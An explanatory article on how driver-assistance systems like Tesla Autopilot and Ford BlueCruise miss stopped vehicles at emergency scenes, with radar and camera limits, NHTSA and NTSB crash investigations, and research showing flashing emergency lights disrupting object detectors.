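# Failures of driver-assistance systems with emergency vehicles, railway crossings and shadows on the road

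## How driver-assistance systems see the road and decide to brake

Driver-assistance systems warn the driver of danger, or steer, accelerate or brake while the driver remains responsible for the car. Most new cars have at least one. The more capable systems steer and control speed together, so on a motorway the driver has little to do except watch. Some of their mistakes recur in recognisable settings. Cars running on these systems have hit vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier accident, slowed sharply on empty roads where shadows lay across the lane, and failed to stop at railway crossings. Much of the public evidence comes from Tesla's cars.

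### The functions, and who is driving

Carmakers sell the same function under many names. *Clearing the Confusion* (2022), by AAA, Consumer Reports, J.D. Power, the National Safety Council, PAVE and SAE, proposes plain ones, and four of its definitions are relevant here. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed set by the driver and slows when necessary to keep a gap from the vehicle in front. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to a likely collision but does not brake. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) gives the same warning and then brakes hard at the last moment. *Cause-and-Effect Analysis of ADAS* (Ayoub, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 62% of respondents wrongly believed that forward collision warning would apply the brakes.

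Adaptive cruise control and lane centring work only when the driver turns them on. AEB does not depend on either. On Tesla's cars, it keeps monitoring the road whether or not cruise control or automatic steering is on, according to *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A car on adaptive cruise control therefore has two separate functions that can brake for an obstacle. Cruise control brakes early and gently, while AEB brakes late and hard. They often share sensors, though, so both can miss an obstacle that the sensors register badly.

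Some cars also let the driver switch AEB off. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes and can recommend but not order changes, criticised Ford for this in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Version 1.4 and later of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, will run only if AEB is on, according to a news report on ArcaMax. The federal rule in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* forbids an off switch in most cars built from September 2029, with exceptions for police vehicles and for special modes such as towing. It also requires AEB to come back on nearly every time the car starts.

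Adaptive cruise control and lane centring running together make a Level 2 system. The term comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2 the person behind the wheel is still driving and must "constantly supervise" the features and steer, brake or accelerate as needed, according to a one-page SAE chart (2021). BlueCruise is Level 2 even though it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla's Autopilot and the system Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are also Level 2. The 2018 edition of SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions* explicitly excludes AEB on its own from driving automation, because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role.

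A Level 2 car relies on its driver to brake if the software misses a stopped vehicle. Tesla's driverless Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, has no conventional steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Its passengers therefore have no brake pedal to press if the software makes the same mistake.

### From the sensor to the brake

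On the night of February 24, 2024, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Ford Mustang Mach-E approached from behind at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) with BlueCruise controlling its steering and speed. The NTSB investigated the crash that followed, and its figures help show what any such system has to do about a stopped car. The work divides roughly into measurement, detection, tracking, a judgement about the car's path, and a braking command, though designs vary and some recent ones train a single neural network to do several steps at once.

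A driver-assistance system first measures the road ahead with sensors such as cameras and radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the parts of a camera as a lens, a mosaic of tiny colour filters, an image sensor and a processor. Light passes through the lens and filters onto the sensor, and the processor turns the signal into a picture, a grid of brightness and colour values that contains no distances. A radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and uses the echoes to calculate an object's distance, direction and approach speed. Five seconds before impact, the Honda was about 167 metres ahead of the Ford. At that range, a car 1.8 metres wide spans about 0.6 of a degree, slightly more than the full moon.

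An object detector then searches the picture. The detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled images. For each object it finds, it outputs a box, a label such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is not necessarily a true probability, so detections of a car that score 0.7 may not be correct 70% of the time. The software discards every detection that scores below a set threshold. Raising this threshold can reduce false detections, but it can also make the system miss more real objects.

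A single picture is weak evidence, so tracking software works out which boxes in successive frames belong to the same object. A track that lasts for several frames is less likely to be a flicker in the image. It also gives an estimate of speed, which one camera picture cannot. But the car keeps moving while the frames accumulate, covering 3.3 metres every tenth of a second at the Ford's speed, and the software can lose a track. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA describes a group of Tesla crashes in poor visibility in which FSD either "lost track of or never detected" the vehicle ahead. These are faults in different parts of the software, though they would feel the same to a passenger.

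A driver-assistance system needs to brake for a stopped car only if that car is in its travel path. The federal standard defines this path as the line that the middle of the moving car's front end traces over the road, and the software has to predict it from the steering, the lane markings and other measurements. An error of one degree in the predicted heading shifts the path by 2.9 metres at 167 metres, most of the width of a lane. That is enough for the software to place a car on the hard shoulder in the lane, or to place the Honda outside it. The system also has to avoid braking for objects low enough to drive over. The standard tests this with a steel plate 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that road crews lay over trenches. The car fails if, as it drives over the plate, it adds 0.25 g or more to whatever braking the driver applies (1 g is the acceleration of gravity). Metal like this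 can give a strong radar echo even when it is safe to drive over, which is one reason radar software has tended to give less weight to stationary echoes.

The San Antonio crash also involved a Chevrolet Cruze, which was travelling ahead of the Ford in the same lane. Moments before the crash, its driver swerved right to avoid the Honda. Engineers call this a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stopped one. A system that has been following the moving car must then switch to tracking the stationary one, with less distance left to brake.

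The last step is the braking command, and it turns on time to collision, the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{ahead}}}$$

For a stopped car the second speed is zero. A car that brakes at a steady rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so it has to start braking when the time to collision is at least $v/2a$. At 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, the Ford would have needed 71 metres and 2.1 seconds. At 0.3 g, a firm version of ordinary slowing, it would have needed about 190 metres and 5.7 seconds. These figures leave out any delay before the brakes take effect. To stop smoothly from motorway speed, adaptive cruise control therefore has to start braking while the obstacle is still far off and looks small. AEB can brake later, when the sensor evidence is better, but the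 faster the car is going, the earlier it has to start.

The Ford was travelling at 120 km/h in the dark, and the NTSB found no record that the system or the driver braked or steered before impact. The Honda's driver died. The lack of braking alone does not show which step failed. The board concluded that the Ford's collision-avoidance functions probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. It added that the new federal standard addresses such scenarios, but the standard does so only partly. It requires AEB to operate at speeds up to 145 km/h, but its track test with a stopped vehicle takes place in daylight and at no more than 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes.

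### What each sensor measures well and badly

Cameras have high resolution and record colour, so they are good at identifying objects and reading signs and lane markings. They measure distance and speed poorly, as a comparison of sensors in *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes, and they perform worse in darkness and glare. Two cameras side by side can triangulate depth, but *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single front camera working mainly in two dimensions as the common arrangement in driver assistance. Radar measures speed accurately and works at night and through rain and fog, but its picture is coarse, reflections produce false echoes, and it is less sensitive to stationary objects. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a precise three-dimensional map, in full darkness or bright sun. It costs more, and heavy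 rain or fog can disturb it, according to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), which argues for the usual remedy of combining sensors so that one makes up for another's weaknesses.

Tesla, by contrast, moved from cameras plus radar to cameras alone from mid-2021. A camera-only car has to infer distance and speed from images instead of measuring them directly. It also has no radar to detect obstacles when the cameras can't see. NHTSA has found that the performance of Tesla's camera-based system "degrades significantly" in glare and in airborne obscurants such as fog or dust. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing the raw camera signal, which it calls direct photon counting, removes the problem with glare. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

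It is hard to measure how much the missing sensors would help. On nuScenes, a public collection of city-driving recordings that researchers use to compare their software, the 67 best methods for locating objects in three dimensions all used lidar, according to *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025). But the ranking rewards exact placement of objects in city traffic, and a car can brake in time for an obstacle whose position it knows only roughly. Ayoub and colleagues note that two sensors may also give inconsistent or even opposite information. The software then has to decide which to trust, while a camera-only car has no conflicts between different types of sensor to resolve.

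### Missed hazards, false alarms and situations not understood

A missed hazard, or false negative, is a real danger that the system does not detect or does not act on, as with the Honda in San Antonio. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reaction to a danger that does not exist. Tesla owners have described many false alarms to NHTSA, known as phantom braking. In these complaints, a car on cruise control at highway speed loses 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with nothing ahead in the lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The complaints are decent evidence that the cars slowed and that the drivers saw no reason for it, but much weaker evidence that the shadows were the cause.

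Either error can arise at any step of the chain. For example, a detector may correctly find a parked car, but the system may still raise a false alarm and brake because the path prediction wrongly puts the parked car in the vehicle's lane.

Recurring failures on the road fall into three types. In one, the car does not respond to a stopped vehicle and hits it, especially at emergency scenes. In another, called phantom braking, the car brakes in response to a harmless pattern.

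Railway crossings are harder to describe in these terms, because the lane ahead may be empty. The danger is a train that has not arrived yet, and the signs of it are flashing lights, a bell or a lowering gate. Software could detect the lights and the rails correctly and still drive on because it fails to understand the situation, if nothing in it connects them with the need to stop short of the track. The families of failure overlap somewhat, because a lowered gate is also a plain object across the lane, and a car that drives through one has missed it. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas with FSD, prompted by 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, and said it would also review how the system behaves near railway crossings, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's report *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

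### How NHTSA investigates

NHTSA reviews owners' complaints, manufacturers' data and crash reports, which manufacturers must file under rules that leave gaps. If the agency sees a trend, it may open an investigation to determine whether a defect poses an "unreasonable risk to safety", the test for a recall, according to *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. A preliminary evaluation gauges how common and serious the problem is. NHTSA then either closes the case or upgrades it to a deeper engineering analysis. For its analysis of Autopilot, described in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes, tested cars, compared Tesla's system with those of other makers and consulted specialists in human behaviour.

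The agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in eight months and an engineering analysis in eighteen. The Tesla cases have taken longer. The preliminary evaluation of phantom braking lasted more than four years, from February 2022 to June 2026, and the one on poor visibility took 17 months to be upgraded to an engineering analysis. The engineering analysis of Autopilot took more than 22 months.

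NHTSA closes cases for different reasons. It ended the Autopilot analysis in April 2024 because Tesla had recalled the cars, and at the same time opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It ended the phantom-braking evaluation without any action by Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard because it had identified no collisions. In that closing document, NHTSA states that closing the investigation is not a finding that no safety-related defect exists, and it reserves the right to act later. Upgrading a case is not a final decision either. The poor-visibility case became an engineering analysis in March 2026, and on July 2 the agency was still asking Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

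## Crashes into stopped vehicles at emergency scenes

A car running on a supervised driver-assistance system sometimes hits a vehicle that is stopped in its lane or jutting into it from the shoulder. The driver is supposed to notice and brake, so such a crash usually involves a lapse by the driver as well as a hazard the system missed. The system's miss is surprising because a fire engine with its lights on is one of the most conspicuous things on a road, and the cars that have hit fire engines carry sensors meant mainly to detect other vehicles.

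### NHTSA's sixteen crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because of eleven crashes in which a Tesla hit at least one vehicle at a scene with emergency crews. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists the crashes, from Culver City, California, in January 2018 to San Diego in July 2021. Most happened after dark. The warnings at the scenes included flashing vehicle lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board and road cones. NHTSA confirmed that Autopilot, or its cruise control alone, was on during the approach in all eleven crashes.

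By June 2022 the count was sixteen crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, removed one crash and added six. The agency removed a crash in Laguna Beach, California, because the vehicle the Tesla hit had been standing out of traffic with no lights on. Three of the added crashes, in Orlando, Petaluma and Desert Center, happened after the investigation opened. Tesla disclosed two more, in Belmont and Mount Pleasant, when NHTSA asked it for data. NHTSA learned of the sixth in March 2022 through its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems. In that crash, a Tesla hit a police vehicle in Texas in 2020. The agency gives the location as El Paso in its text and Houston in its list.

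The 16 crashes injured 15 people and killed one. All happened on controlled-access highways, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps. Tesla tells owners to use automatic steering on such roads, so this pattern may only reflect where drivers turn the system on.

Forward collision warnings came on immediately before impact in most of the sixteen crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact. A car at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels 29 metres in a second, so all this happened very close to the obstacle. In most cases, then, the car detected something ahead, but too late to avoid hitting it. NHTSA did not explain why Autopilot disengaged when it did. According to the NTSB, the reporting order covers any serious crash in which the system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, so a late disengagement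 does not exempt a crash.

In crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact, which is about 230 metres at 65 mph. Some drivers may have had less time, but the obstacle typically did not appear suddenly.

### Why cruise control discounts objects that stand still

The way radar distinguishes vehicles from their surroundings partly explains these crashes. Radar uses the Doppler shift, the change in a returning wave's frequency caused by motion, to measure how fast the car is closing on each object. If a car travels at 29 metres per second behind a truck travelling at 25, it closes on the truck at 4 metres per second. It closes on stationary objects ahead, such as bridges and signs, at 29 metres per second, so the software can classify the truck as a vehicle with fair confidence.

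If the truck is parked, the radar measures it closing at 29 metres per second, the car's own speed. It measures almost the same speed for the bridge behind the truck, the sign next to it and the manhole cover in front of it. An object off to one side closes slightly more slowly, at the car's speed multiplied by the cosine of the object's angle from the direction of travel. But for a sign 141 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side, the difference is about 2 centimetres per second, too small for a car's radar to use. The software therefore cannot use speed to distinguish the truck from the scenery and has to rely on position.

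Radar locates objects imprecisely. Its angular resolution, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, typical for car radar, and an antenna 10 centimetres wide give 0.039 radians, or 2.2 degrees. At 141 metres that angle spans 5.5 metres, which is wider than a US highway lane (about 3.7 metres). Two stationary echoes at the same distance merge into one if they are less than 5.5 metres apart, so a truck in the lane can blend with a sign on the verge. Radar can locate a single isolated echo more finely than this, but roadsides produce many echoes. Height is no easier to measure, because from 141 metres away the underside of a bridge 5 metres above the road is only about 2 degrees above the radar's horizontal.

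The usual remedy is to give stationary echoes little or no weight until something else confirms them. Objects that the radar has already tracked in motion are an exception, because they can't be fixed structures such as bridges. Adaptive cruise control can therefore follow slowing traffic to a halt but ignore a truck that was already stationary when it came into range.

The NTSB found that the cruise control on Ford's Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 mph, even if the sensors have detected it. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the limit as 62 mph (100 km/h), and neither agency explains the difference. Ford told the NTSB that it designed the system this way because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles,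 and because sudden, unnecessary braking affects surrounding traffic. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system but does not mention the limit.

At 70 mph, a Mach-E on cruise control does not slow down for a stopped truck. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a hazard that arises because the design cannot handle the situation, even though no component has failed. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has no such speed cut-off, but it brakes only when it detects a hazard with high confidence.

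Radar filtering cannot explain every crash of this type, because Tesla moved to cameras alone from mid-2021. A single camera has to infer that a vehicle is standing still from the way its image grows. When a car travelling at 29 metres per second is 141 metres from the vehicle, the image grows by about 2% in a tenth of a second, which is less than one pixel if the vehicle is 30 pixels wide. Over a full second the image grows by 26%, which is easy to measure, but by then the car has travelled 29 metres. Nobody outside Tesla can tell from the published findings how much this difficulty contributed to any particular crash.

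### Stopping distance and the cut-out

At 65 mph, or 29.06 metres per second, the stopping distance $v^2/2a$ differs greatly between hard and gentle braking:

$$\frac{29.06^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 60\ \text{m} \qquad\qquad \frac{29.06^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 141\ \text{m}$$

The higher rate, 7 m/s², is typical of AEB, and the lower rate, 3 m/s², is about the hardest braking that cruise control applies in ordinary use. Neither figure includes any delay before the brakes act.

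The car takes 2.8 seconds to cross the 81 metres between those two points. Over that stretch, a cruise control designed to stop smoothly would already be slowing the car, but AEB would not yet be braking. The radar can also place the truck much better as the car gets closer. At 60 metres, the 2.2-degree spread covers only 2.3 metres, which is less than the width of the lane. By then, only hard braking will stop the car in time. This fits the timing in NHTSA's sixteen crashes, where warnings and emergency braking often occurred, but late.

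A cut-out removes much of that distance. Suppose a car at 65 mph follows another by two seconds, or 58 metres, and the leading driver swerves 29 metres short of a parked truck. The following car is then 87 metres from the truck and three seconds from hitting it. Hard braking can still prevent the crash if it starts within about 0.9 seconds. At 3 m/s², the car would hit the truck at about 40 mph even if it started braking immediately.

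The change of target is also a problem. Until the leading car swerves, it hides the truck from the camera and gives cruise control a moving vehicle to follow. After the swerve, the only object in the lane is one that the radar has never tracked in motion, and the software tends to discount echoes from such objects. If it discounts this one, it treats the lane as empty, and cruise control accelerates to the speed the driver has set, as it normally does in an empty lane.

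Makers other than Tesla and Ford also have this problem. In 2018 Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, included cut-outs in a preliminary evaluation of adaptive cruise control on ten models, including an Audi A6, a Toyota Corolla and a Volvo V60. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reports that several models performed inadequately when they approached a stationary vehicle. It also reconstructs a real cut-out almost second by second.

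### Culver City, 2018

At about 8:40 a.m. on January 22, 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S was in the car-pool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City with Autopilot on. A fire truck with its emergency lights on stood diagonally across the lane ahead. Its crew had come to deal with a collision on the opposite carriageway about 25 minutes earlier.

Between seven and four seconds before impact, the Tesla was following a large SUV or pickup at a steady 21 mph. The gap shrank from 148 to 108 feet (45 to 33 metres) as the leading vehicle slowed. Three to four seconds before impact, the leading vehicle moved right, out of the lane. With nothing left to follow, the Tesla sped up towards the 80 mph cruise speed its driver had set about five minutes earlier. It detected a stationary object and sounded a warning 0.49 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking did not activate, the driver did not brake,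 and the car hit the fire truck at 31 mph. The driver told investigators he had not seen the truck. He reported no injuries, and the fire truck was empty.

If the Tesla accelerated evenly from 21 to 31 mph over the last three seconds, it was about 35 metres from the fire truck when those three seconds began. Stopping from 21 mph takes about 15 metres at 3 m/s² and a little over 6 metres at 7 m/s². The car therefore had ample room to brake gently, and the cut-out alone did not make the crash unavoidable. The car detected the truck too late, when less than 7 metres remained and full braking would still have left an impact at about 20 mph.

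The reason for the late detection is less clear. Tesla told the NTSB that its AEB braked only if radar and camera agreed, and that the system could be slow to classify a vehicle with a complex or unusual shape as a threat, or fail to do so. A fire truck seen at an angle might well have such a shape. But investigators had no data from the camera, so they could not tell whether the camera failed to recognise the truck, the software discounted the radar echo, or both.

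Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially if the car was traveling above 50 mph and the vehicle ahead of it moved out of the lane, leaving a stopped vehicle in its path. The car in Culver City stayed well below that speed in the 15 seconds before the crash.

### The two fatal Ford crashes

The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio crash of February 2024 was not a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead changes lanes and suddenly reveals a stopped one. The Chevrolet ahead of the Ford did swerve around the stopped Honda, but its driver saw the collision in her mirror, by her own estimate 5 to 15 seconds after changing lanes, so the Ford was not directly behind her. The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's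 speed, which was plenty of time for a human driver watching the road to react.

BlueCruise had the same amount of time to react, but the Ford was traveling at nearly 75 mph, well above the speed at which its cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles. The driver had not switched off automatic emergency braking (AEB), but it never commanded braking. The computer module that should have stored the sensor readings recorded nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power, so nobody knows whether the radar or the camera detected the Honda.

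Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit a stopped car on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. The Ford rounded a slight curve in a work zone at 72 mph, where the limit was 45, and struck the Elantra. Both of the other drivers died. This time the module recorded the last two seconds, five times a second. It also recorded the system's confidence in its detections on a scale from 0 to 5. This scale is separate from an object detector's 0-to-1 score, and Ford's AEB brakes only at level 5.

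| Seconds before impact | Approximate distance to the Elantra | What radar and camera together registered | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | 64 to 57 m | A moving vehicle, about 5 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 51 to 19 m | No vehicle | 0 |
| 0.4 | 15 m | A stationary vehicle ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | 8 m | A stationary vehicle ahead | 0 |
| 0 | 0 m | A stationary vehicle; the system had just requested a warning | 0 |

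The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had swerved around the stopped cars and lost control. That suggests a cut-out, but two seconds of data do not show when the Genesis left the lane, and the NTSB did not resolve the question.

For the next full second the system registered no vehicle, although the Elantra was straight ahead. The forward camera took a picture in that interval, one second before impact. The stored copy measures only 120 by 160 pixels, but investigators could make out the car in the lane and what appeared to be a person beside it. The software had not identified the car as a threat. According to the NTSB, the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from a radar echo without support from the camera, which may not have been enough to trigger AEB.

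Earlier detection would have greatly reduced the impact speed, even without preventing the crash. Full braking at 7 m/s² from two seconds out would have cut it from 72 mph to about 24 mph, while braking from 0.4 seconds out would have cut it only to about 64 mph. In a similar NTSB example for San Antonio, a car that starts emergency braking 146 feet (45 metres) short of the obstacle hits it at 39 mph instead of 74 mph. The board cites a study of US crash data in which the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

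Ford told the board that it would not expect any current AEB system based on radar and cameras to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake when the car is travelling at high speed in the dark. The Mach-E had performed well in the standard safety tests, but when Ford built these cars, the two main US programmes tested AEB against a stopped vehicle only up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP only up to 50 mph.

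NHTSA found four more frontal collisions in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es and two involved other models with Ford's hands-on version of the system. Owners also described near misses in which the cruise control did not slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, and either they had to brake hard or automatic emergency braking activated. NHTSA concluded in January 2025 that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors".

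### Whether the emergency vehicle matters

In the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, the struck vehicles were ordinary cars, and the system failed much as it had at emergency scenes. NHTSA's list also includes crash-attenuator trucks, which road crews park behind their work so that a cushion on the back absorbs the impact of a car that fails to stop. These are not emergency vehicles, though they too usually carry flashing lights or an arrow board. In Laguna Beach, the Tesla hit a vehicle with no lights on.

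The larger crash counts also suggest that the problem extends beyond emergency scenes. Krisher (2022), in *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious*, reported that NHTSA was also looking at similar crashes without emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs. By the time it closed the case, the agency had counted 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, 13 of them fatal (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, NHTSA, 2024). It studied in detail 143 of these crashes, which happened between January 2018 and August 2022. The sixteen emergency and roadwork crashes fall within the same period, and if all of them are in that group, they make up about 11% of it. The wider category also includes crashes that did not involve a stationary vehicle, such as collisions with a truck turning across the Tesla's path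 and with a child getting off a school bus.

An 11% share could still mean that emergency scenes are a particular problem for these systems. Stopped fire engines are rare on a motorway, so the share could be far higher than chance would produce. Checking this would require figures for how often Teslas on Autopilot pass emergency scenes, and how often they pass other stopped vehicles, without hitting anything. NHTSA gives neither figure. It also selected the original eleven crashes because emergency crews were present, so the crews' presence in all eleven is not evidence that it caused them.

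Some features of emergency scenes could make detection harder. Crews often park at an angle, which changes the outline a camera has to recognise, and at night their flashing lights may disturb the camera image. Crews may also block a live lane for half an hour, long enough for thousands of cars to approach. On balance, the evidence indicates that emergency vehicles are hit mainly because they are a common kind of stationary obstacle. Such obstacles are already difficult to detect, and an emergency vehicle's lights, shape or position may add to the difficulty.

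### What is known about the cause

The evidence on cause is strongest for the Ford crashes. At the speeds in San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford's cruise control would not respond to a stationary vehicle, regardless of what the sensors detected. In Philadelphia, the measured confidence also never rose high enough to trigger AEB. Ford pointed out, in a CNN report carried by KTVZ, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That finding is compatible with a functional insufficiency, which can exist without any part failing.

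The evidence is weaker for Tesla. The Culver City data show a late detection and no emergency braking, which the company's account of its AEB plausibly explains. NHTSA's summary of the sixteen crashes gives group averages but does not trace the sensor readings in any of them. Radar filtering probably contributed to some of the crashes involving older cars, but the published findings do not prove it for any one crash.

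In all three crashes, the NTSB names the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause or part of it. It lists the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor only for San Antonio. For Philadelphia, it instead cites the car's speed and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise follow the speed limit more closely.

Much of the information needed to settle the technical question is missing. US rules do not require carmakers to record what a Level 2 system detected before a crash, so investigators depend on whatever data the maker chose to store. The NTSB report gives Ford's confidence scale but does not explain how the software calculates a score, so it is unclear why the Elantra scored 0. In 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla and twelve other manufacturers about the engineering of their Level 2 systems. Its closing analysis compares how the makers keep drivers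 attentive, but not how their software treats stationary objects. In October 2021, NHTSA also ordered Tesla to explain the nondisclosure agreements that some customers had signed to try early versions of Full Self-Driving.

Carmakers do not always know that a crash has happened. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash when the NTSB called a month afterwards. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all makers. Tesla's cars send crash data back automatically, so the gap is weak evidence of whose system is safer. Tesla's count is also incomplete. The company mostly receives data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record, according to NHTSA.

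In June 2025, five months into its engineering analysis, NHTSA demanded more details about Ford's BlueCruise in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). After the NTSB announced its findings in 2026, NHTSA said it had three investigations of the system pending, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

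## How flashing emergency lights disturb camera detection

Flashing lights help people notice an emergency vehicle, but they may make it harder for a camera-based detector to find. The hypothesis is that the lights make the detector's confidence score for a plainly visible vehicle fluctuate. The score $s_t$ in video frame $t$ would stay above the detection threshold $\theta$ with the lights off, but fall below it in some frames with the lights flashing. In those frames, the software would have no detected vehicle to brake for.

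Ordinary glare, such as that from a low sun, washes out the picture for as long as the light shines into the lens, but an emergency vehicle should reappear between flashes of its lights. Tesla's cars have software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA reviewed, that software failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. It might not detect the problem at all when the picture is bad for only a fraction of a second at a time.

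The hypothesis also does not concern whether the software classifies the vehicle as an emergency vehicle. A car can brake for a fire engine that its detector labels "truck". Recognising emergency lights is a separate task, in which brightness helps. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to look only for lit blue lights, using about 3,000 images from videos of European emergency vehicles. It found 94.1% of the lights in the test images.

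### The PaniCar experiment

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a white Honda Civic through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The Honda carried red and blue emergency lights from an online shop, which were off for the first 15 seconds and on for the next 15. The team then ran four widely used open detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on about 540 frames from each half of the video.

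With the lights off, the detectors scored the car above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those of YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN sometimes fell below 0.4. SSD's score fell from 0.98 to 0.03 in one pair of frames from the Tesla camera, but a single pair doesn't establish how low the score usually is.

The team also made one-minute recordings, this time using a blue light, with a Samsung phone and seven commercial driver-assistance products: the Tesla, a car from an unnamed "manufacturer C", and five dashcams with functions such as lane or collision warnings. SSD's scores again fell below 0.4, although with some cameras they were unsteady even before the light came on. The seven products served only as cameras, and the scores come from the open detectors, so they do not show what the software in the Tesla or the dashcams would have detected.

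The timing of the swings is good evidence that the light caused them. Feldman and colleagues split the scores from one dashcam recording into their component frequencies. The scores from all four detectors had a peak at about 1.3 cycles per second when the light was on, and no peak when it was off. A light sensor pointed at the lamp measured the same frequency.

The researchers' explanation is lens flare, the haze and streaks that appear when bright light scatters inside a lens. The car's colours had clearly shifted between the two SSD frames they compared. The detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, in which few cars probably looked like that.

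Other researchers have also found that flare confuses detectors. In *FlareX* (2025), flare hid bicycles and motorcycles. In *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline* (2023), a streak of flare hid a motorcycle, and a detector mistook reflections inside the lens for a car and a traffic light. Flare can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed hazards. Both papers give only a handful of example pictures, so they are little evidence of how often these errors happen.

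Detectors also fluctuate somewhat in normal conditions. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) found that the number of objects one detector counted in a motionless scene varied by up to 14% under steady light. Fluorescent lighting, which flickers, made a statistically significant difference to the counts. Some of the variation in any test with flashing lights is therefore ordinary noise, but that noise would not match the timing of the flashes.

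The size of the effect depended heavily on the lights. Feldman and colleagues filmed 14 flash patterns, seven from the blue set and seven from the red and blue set. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN still found the car in about 90% of frames at a threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue set, about 20% of its scores were below 0.4, so it would miss the car in roughly one frame in five even at a threshold of 0.4, which would hardly ever happen with the blue set.

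Tracking software does not necessarily bridge such gaps in detection. The team added three public trackers, DeepSORT, OC-SORT and ByteTrack, to Faster R-CNN, and none made up for the lost detections. A carmaker could still set its own tracker to remember a vehicle for longer.

### Darkness, distance and colour

To test the effect of darkness, the team placed the phone five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta and filmed it ten times, at 15-minute intervals, as daylight faded. Detection scores remained high in good light or with the emergency lights off, but varied much more in the dark with the lights flashing. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. With a threshold of 0.5, it would still have detected the car in every frame of both videos, so the effect does not always cause a detector to miss a vehicle.

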